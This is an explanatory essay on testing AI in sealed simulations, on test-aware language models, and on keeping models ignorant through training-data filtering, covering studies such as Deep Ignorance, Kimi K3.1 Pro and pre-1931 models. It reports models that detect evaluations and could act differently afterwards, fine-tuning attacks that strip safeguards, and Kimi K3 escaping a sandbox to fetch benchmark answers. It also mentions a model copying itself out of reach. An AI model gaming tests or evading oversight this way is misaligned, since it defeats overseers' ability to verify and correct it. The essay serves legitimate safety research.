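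In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce during training, so it made sense to collect every one. When keys were plentiful and chests scarce, the agents collected far more keys than they could use, apparently because they had learned to value the keys themselves.

An agent in a simbox could also learn the wrong goal. In a small village, "help others" may lead to the same actions as "help those who look like me" or "help those who may repay me". To tell these goals apart, designers would have to include strangers who look different and can never return a favour. Putting the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels made the CoinRun agents miss it much less often. Such variation works well if designers know which goals an agent might confuse.

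Cannell would use a wide variety of tests, from simple choices to struggles for control of a world. He argues that an invented world can test altruism well because altruism depends much less on the details of physics than something like a nuclear explosion does. A reviewer of his essay doubts that small worlds are enough. The reviewer argues that a village might reveal a psychopath but not how an agent treats outsiders. A world with few resources might also give an agent no reason to become ambitious.

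Suppose an agent behaves well in 300 situations drawn at random from a huge collection. If it behaved badly in 1% of the collection, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 300, so its failure rate in the collection is probably below 1%. This result doesn't show how the agent would behave in situations outside the collection. A simbox deliberately leaves out modern computers, the internet and the agent's discovery that its whole life was a test.

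The simulation might also contain no real people. When a critic asked whether they would take part, Cannell said that they might help in the early stages but would not be necessary later. He wants agents to learn to serve many kinds of minds, with humans as just one kind among them. The critic doubted that this is as simple as it sounds, because a mechanical puppet can look as if it has a mind, and an AI that devoted itself to giving such puppets more options would be making a serious mistake.

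Chalmers and Cannell also differ on what to release. Chalmers would eventually release the AI that researchers had observed. Cannell mainly wants to test designs, and once a design passed, developers would normally use the same code to train a new agent on real-world data. The new agent's behaviour would depend on experiences that the tested agents never had, and the same critic feared that code that produced a kind agent in the simulation might produce a dangerous one outside it.

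Cannell's judges could look at the agents' thoughts as well as their actions. He expects agents to have an inner monologue that operators could search, and suggests training other models to examine the rest of their thinking. But several people who discussed this with him said they could turn off their own inner monologue and still think. He also accepts that inspecting every important decision closely may take too many resources.

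Silver hopes to learn about safety from how simulated agents treat weaker ones, which also requires inferring how agents would behave outside the simulation from how they behave inside it. Varied tests would be worth running because they could catch many bad designs, but they give much weaker grounds for trusting a design that passes.

### Models that suspect a test

Cannell's worry about judgment is now a practical one with today's language models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory as research assistants to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The researchers also examined whether the models could distinguish such a test from real use.

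By December 2026, models' ability to recognise tests had become a serious problem for testers. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. This makes their good behaviour harder to interpret. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in its pre-release tests, several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that a system that can both deceive and recognise tests could look harmless during testing and act differently afterwards.

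Agents that grew up without any idea of AI or testing would lack the knowledge that lets today's models easily suspect they are being tested. This makes simboxes more relevant than they were in 2022. However, they would not quickly fix current models, which have already read about AI tests and would recognise a fantasy village as fiction. Developers would have to start again with agents that had never read such material. As a more immediate remedy, Apollo Research recommends giving outside testers deeper access to models so they can look for suspicions the models do not write down.

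### What could a sealed AI do for us?

The researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, has proposed training an AI only on data that would be just as likely in another universe, where atoms follow Bohr's early model instead of modern quantum mechanics and the AI was built by octopus-like minds made of silicon compounds. The AI could then learn nothing that distinguishes our universe from that one.

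In an online discussion of boxed AI, one participant hoped that it could still work on technology, and perhaps even economics, without performing worse. Another replied that isolation would rule out nearly all work on either, because both depend on facts about the real world. For example, the chemical industry would be different if atoms followed Bohr's model, as would the clothing industry if everyone lived underwater.

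To design faster computer chips, for example, an AI would need to know how today's factories work, what tools are available, and what customers want a chip to do. An AI with full knowledge of our world could also design the factory, buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits, while a sealed AI could at most solve a few narrow mathematical problems along the way. The first participant accepted that this might be a big concern, but still wanted experiments to test how much a sealed AI could do.

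The rule limits mathematics least, because a proof is valid in any universe. The sceptic doubted that this would help much with safety, since no proposed solution to the alignment problem is held up by an unproved conjecture. But mathematical results can be very useful elsewhere, for example in designing better algorithms, and that usefulness can also make them dangerous. A fast method for factoring large numbers would help people break widely used codes, even if the AI that found it had been given no information about codes.

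TabPFN, which was trained only on invented tables but is used on real ones, suggests a compromise. An AI raised in a sealed simulation could likewise be given a hospital's records to help with a medical problem, but it would then no longer be sealed off from information about us. That may be a good trade-off for a narrow program, but a much more capable system could learn a great deal about people from the same records.

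The sceptic thought a fully sealed AI would be mostly useless, but saw some value in using it to test possible solutions to the alignment problem. That would be worthwhile, but it again raises the question of whether an AI's behaviour inside the simulation predicts its behaviour outside.

### A rival without a box

A commenter asked Cannell how an AI that Google DeepMind raised in a sealed world would help if, a year later, Meta trained an equally powerful one on the open internet. The sealed AI couldn't stop Meta's AI from doing harm unless DeepMind let it out, and then people would no longer be relying on the seal for safety.

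Cannell replied that a simbox is used to develop a safe design, and that the finished AI would not stay in it permanently. If DeepMind were first to produce a safe and powerful system, he expected its lead to grow so quickly that Meta would no longer matter. Companies could also share their simulation software and compete on the same tests of altruism while keeping their designs secret.

Testing an AI in a sealed simulation only works if the careful company finishes first, or if all its rivals agree to run the tests too. Chalmers warned that commercial and military competition might push developers to ignore safety constraints. His advice to go slowly makes this problem worse, because every extra month of testing gives a less careful rival time to catch up.

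### The cost of one more training run

Cannell thinks using simboxes could require little extra training. If developers need N training runs to find a good design, they can do all of them in simboxes and then add one final run in the real world, for a total of N + 1. If N is 50, the final run adds 2% to the number of runs.

He also estimated that the extra run would cost less than $10 million, with the work spread over many processors. He assumed that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁶ operations per second and that growing up takes about 10⁹ seconds, or roughly 30 years. That comes to 10²⁵ operations, which would have taken one graphics processor of the time about 300 years.

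The estimate depends on the experimental runs costing much more in total than the final one. If developers experimented on small models and spent most of their budget on one full-sized run, a second full-sized run could almost double the cost.

A more serious objection is that a sealed agent can't have most of the existing human writing that developers use to train ordinary models. Its world must therefore provide other experiences from which it can learn as much. One critic argued that this would be more like simulating a civilisation than training a single agent.

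Cannell answered that people were just as intelligent before the internet. He expected an agent to need about 20 years of experience, which many copies could collect in parallel and share. He compared this with VPT, an OpenAI program that learned *Minecraft* from the equivalent of about ten years of play. But VPT learned largely from videos of people playing, so it is a poor example of learning without human data. XLand's agents, which used no such data, each needed the equivalent of centuries of play.

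Cannell's arithmetic may therefore be right for a future AI that learns as efficiently as a person, but with the methods researchers have tried so far, sealed training would probably cost much more than he suggests.

### What would we owe the simulated minds?

If the agents were conscious, deleting them might be like killing people. Chalmers says switching off a world full of conscious AIs would be a form of genocide. Researchers who disliked what they saw could instead slow the simulation while they worked on other worlds.

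Cannell suggests storing any agents that matter morally so that someone could revive them later. He thinks a mind like ours could eventually run on 10 watts, using roughly 100 kilowatt-hours a year, or about $10 of electricity. Running 100 billion minds would then cost about a trillion dollars a year, a small part of the world's economic output. The plan depends on computers becoming as efficient as the brain and on future people being willing to pay.

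He also hopes designers could avoid or fake some of the agents' pain. But his tests require worlds where agents struggle to survive and one eventually gains power over the rest. A test of altruism is most informative when the agent can gain by hurting someone else, so some designs will fail the test by hurting other agents.

To prevent suffering, the simulation could use victims without minds, like the background characters in a video game. But an agent might then learn to care about anything that looks and talks like a person. If it learned to recognise real minds instead, it might treat the characters as objects and fail a test it would have passed with real victims.

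Cannell thinks the danger of human extinction should for now outweigh our duties to simulated minds. This view is easier to accept for a few short experiments than for the long series of worlds his plan requires, where any suffering would recur each time a design failed.

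## Language models kept ignorant of chosen subjects

Sealed-world proposals depend on an AI's ignorance of our world, but nobody has yet built a capable AI this ignorant. The nearest evidence comes from language models trained on a large body of text that omits one subject, or everything written after a certain year. Researchers can compare such a model with one trained on the missing text to see how much the gap limits it and how long the gap lasts.

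### Taking a subject out of the training text

Developers usually try to make a language model safe after pretraining, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests, but this leaves the dangerous information in its weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes the effect of such training as a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. A little further training can remove the wrapper, since it only has to bring back answers the model already knows. Most safeguards of this kind fail within a few hundred training steps. This is a serious weakness in open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter them and the developer can't recall them.

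If the model was never trained on the information, an attacker can't recover it from the model. They have to find the facts, turn them into training material and train the model on it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They measured the model's knowledge with harmless questions on related topics, such as laboratory techniques. To filter the training text, they had a language model list technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then used a program to search every training document for those terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data. The rest could go to a classifier, a small network trained to tell worrying documents from ordinary biology. An article on hand-washing that used "pathogen" and one other listed term would reach the classifier and probably pass. The classifier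 used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and deleted every flagged document. A milder version used the classifier only on the text for the last phase of pretraining. Of every 1,000 documents in that phase, the word list flagged about 94, and the classifier deleted 50 of those and kept the other 44.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The standard test of what the models knew has four options per question, so random guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the model rated each answer separately and could not compare the options.

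The filtered models scored at about chance level on the second test. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. Deleting about 8% of the documents did no visible harm, which is encouraging, but these were small models, weaker than others of their size, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that standard tests might miss some of the damage.

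### How long the ignorance lasted

To attack the filtered models, the researchers trained them further on documents about the missing subject. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards could withstand. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a model to scramble its internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. A company could therefore disable circuit breaking by accident when adapting a model to its own documents.

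In absolute terms the attack was small, taking about 17 hours on two graphics processors and 305 million tokens, roughly 0.05% of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more for very little money. They think good training material would be the main obstacle. The documents and test questions they used had cost another group more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to obtain. Filtering thus makes restoring the knowledge more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

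The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about the subject. They had a language model add subtle and glaring errors to the documents, then included the altered versions in the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling real biology writing helped the models guess what a right answer looks like. This is a mild warning for designers of a simbox, who would replace dangerous subjects with invented ones, because an invented substitute may still teach some of the original.

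Filtering seems to keep models from learning facts but not from behaving badly. Other groups had removed toxic and harmful text from training data, and their models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. One explanation is that a model has to recognise harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise scientific fact appears in only a few documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, almost anywhere in its training data. If they are right, removing all descriptions of cruelty from an AI's training data might not prevent it from being cruel.

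### Information supplied at the time of use

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when they were given the summary. Circuit breaking prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when attackers both supplied the summary and trained the model further.

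The test was easy by design, because a person with no training in biology could also have answered from the summary. The result shows that a filtered model can still read about the missing subject, but not that it could do an expert's work from a collection of papers. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool without the model. That argument is good for single facts but less convincing for a project that draws on hundreds of papers, where a capable model could save somebody years of study.

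The same property can be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own computers. It could leave a sensitive subject out of the weights and connect the model to a database on that subject only for users it trusts. Karpathy's cognitive core would similarly separate thinking from facts.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried a form of filtering on a far larger model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the company's open-weight Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning. The model had become steadily better at attacking software as this training grew, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Moonshot traced the improvement to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and security material in the data for mid-training, a phase between pretraining and the final training. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming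 tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which the model has to break into real programs through recently disclosed flaws. The model gets the source code, a short hint and three attempts. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

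The released model therefore kept about five sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. The cuts look more effective when measured by failures, because the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. A harder test, on which neither version scored near 100%, would better show how much ability the model lost.

General skill probably explains much of what remained. To exploit a flaw, a programmer has to read unfamiliar code, guess how it will handle strange input, run it, and try again when the guess is wrong. Repairing a bug takes nearly the same steps. A developer who removes lessons on hacking but keeps lessons on programming will therefore leave most of the necessary skills in place. By contrast, a model can't easily work out a specific fact about a virus from the rest of biology.

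But the model may have learned about hacking before any material was cut. It was built on Kimi K3, and the cuts that Maier describes affected only the later stages of training. If Kimi K3's original pretraining data covered computer security, as seems likely, its successor already had that knowledge and only lacked practice. Separating the two explanations would require training a model from scratch without any security material and then teaching it to program.

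Moonshot's result has other limits. The company designed and ran the test itself, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison with the released model alone, because they also need the version that had no cuts. The test covers breaking into programs, but not other parts of an attack, such as deceiving employees. The source code and the hint also made it an open-book test, the kind in which O'Brien's filtered models did well. The test also doesn't measure how much further training would restore the lost ability, which is the most important question about weights that anyone can change. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly evaluated the previous model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A similar evaluation of both versions of the new model would be much stronger evidence.

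Even a perfect filter would have affected only one model. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker could use that instead.

### Models that have read nothing recent

Other researchers leave out everything written after a certain date. Economists want such models for testing forecasts, because predicting a stock market crash isn't a fair test for a model trained on text about that crash. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several others. Ranke-4B has 4 billion parameters and comes in versions whose training text ends between 1913 and 1946. TypewriterLM has about 7 billion parameters and was trained on English text from before 1913.

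When talkie came out in April 2026, its 13 billion parameters made it the largest of these models. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes training it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court judgments. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model called a second world war unlikely and described 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels.

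Levine and colleagues also trained a second model with the same design and amount of computing, but on modern web pages. The model trained on older text did worse on standard tests, though removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two had similar basic language and number skills. Some of the remaining difference comes from poor scanning. In a separate experiment, models learned only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions of old books as from human transcriptions.

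The researchers then tested whether a model trained on no text about digital computers could write programs in Python. They showed it a few example programs and gave it a hundred attempts at each new problem. Models trained on old text did far worse than those trained on the web, but they improved slowly with size. They solved only problems that needed a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the researchers gave the model a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and asked it to write the decoding function. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests it understood the idea of an inverse. It may have, but a model could also find a one-character change by luck in a hundred attempts.

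Further training made much more difference than a few examples. ricdomolm's *talkie-1930-coder* describes training the 1930 model on 100,000 records of software repairs, then testing it on 446 real faults in modern programs. It fixed 4.48% of them on average. Its web-trained twin fixed 5.75% after the same extra training. Two of the 1930 model's five runs fixed 23 faults each, as did two of the three runs in ricdomolm's *talkie-web-coder*.

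After about 2,000 training steps, a model with no text from the computer age had nearly caught up with its twin, whose pretraining had included text about computers throughout. But both scores are very low, and the twin's advantage might be much larger on a test where either model succeeded more often. An automated news summary, PulseAugur's *Vintage AI trained on 1930s data learns to code*, describes the 1930 model fixing a fault in a Python library after training on only 250 examples. This is only one repaired fault, but researchers could easily measure how the success rate rises between 250 examples and 100,000.

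Keeping recent facts out proved difficult. The model's knowledge was supposed to stop at 1930, but it includes the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. Such facts get in through books with the wrong date in the catalogue, or through a modern editor's introduction to an old text. Newer scanning software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts into the text. Modern influence also came from Anthropic's Claude, which Levine and colleagues used to judge the model's answers while training it to hold a conversation. An earlier version came out of this training answering in the style of internet lists.

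### Hassabis's 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested using a historical cutoff to test for artificial general intelligence. As Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports, he would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915.

Michael Hla has tried something similar on a small scale. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes his 3.3-billion-parameter model, trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla then used reinforcement learning to make it reason about observations that the physics of the time couldn't explain, such as the way light knocks electrons out of metal (one resulting model is *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*). This is easier than what Hassabis has in mind, because whoever chose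 those observations already knew which ones would overturn physics, while a scientist in 1900 had to pick them out from thousands of other puzzles.

Passing the 1911 test would be an extraordinary achievement, but it wouldn't show that an AI could discover physics from inside an invented world. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's laws. A model trained on the writing of the time would have all of this to work from, unlike an agent raised on generated games. A single footnote by a later editor could also invalidate the test by revealing the answer.

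If an AI can pass this test by working out general relativity from the physics of 1911, it can probably also work out some of the dangerous knowledge that developers remove from its training text, which would make filtering less reliable. Today's models with historical cutoffs are nowhere near passing, but they are also much smaller than the leading models and were trained on far less text.

### From a missing subject to a missing world

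These experiments give some support to the idea of isolating an AI from knowledge. Filtering kept a subject out of a model with little downside, and the model did not regain it through ordinary use or under a fairly determined attack. An AI raised in a sealed world would lack much more than one subject. O'Brien's models already knew English and ordinary biology, which gave them a basis for learning the missing material. An agent that had known only coloured shapes would see a page of English as meaningless marks, and could take a long time to learn anything from it.

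An AI trained only in abstract environments might not stay ignorant for long once its operators began teaching it about our world. The filtered models stayed ignorant through 10,000 steps of further training partly because small models like these learn slowly from it. AdA needed only minutes to adapt to a new task, and an AI with general intelligence should learn at least as quickly from far richer material.

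A capable system may also look for the missing information itself. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 for escaping a test sandbox to find a benchmark's answers online. This required only the knowledge that answers might exist and of where people usually keep them. An agent from an invented world would lack this knowledge at first, but it could acquire it soon after its operators gave it a connection.

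Operators would still have one advantage over teachers of people, because they could save a copy of the system before each lesson and go back to it if the lesson went badly. This would completely restore the system's ignorance, unless it had already sent a message or a copy of itself somewhere they couldn't reach.
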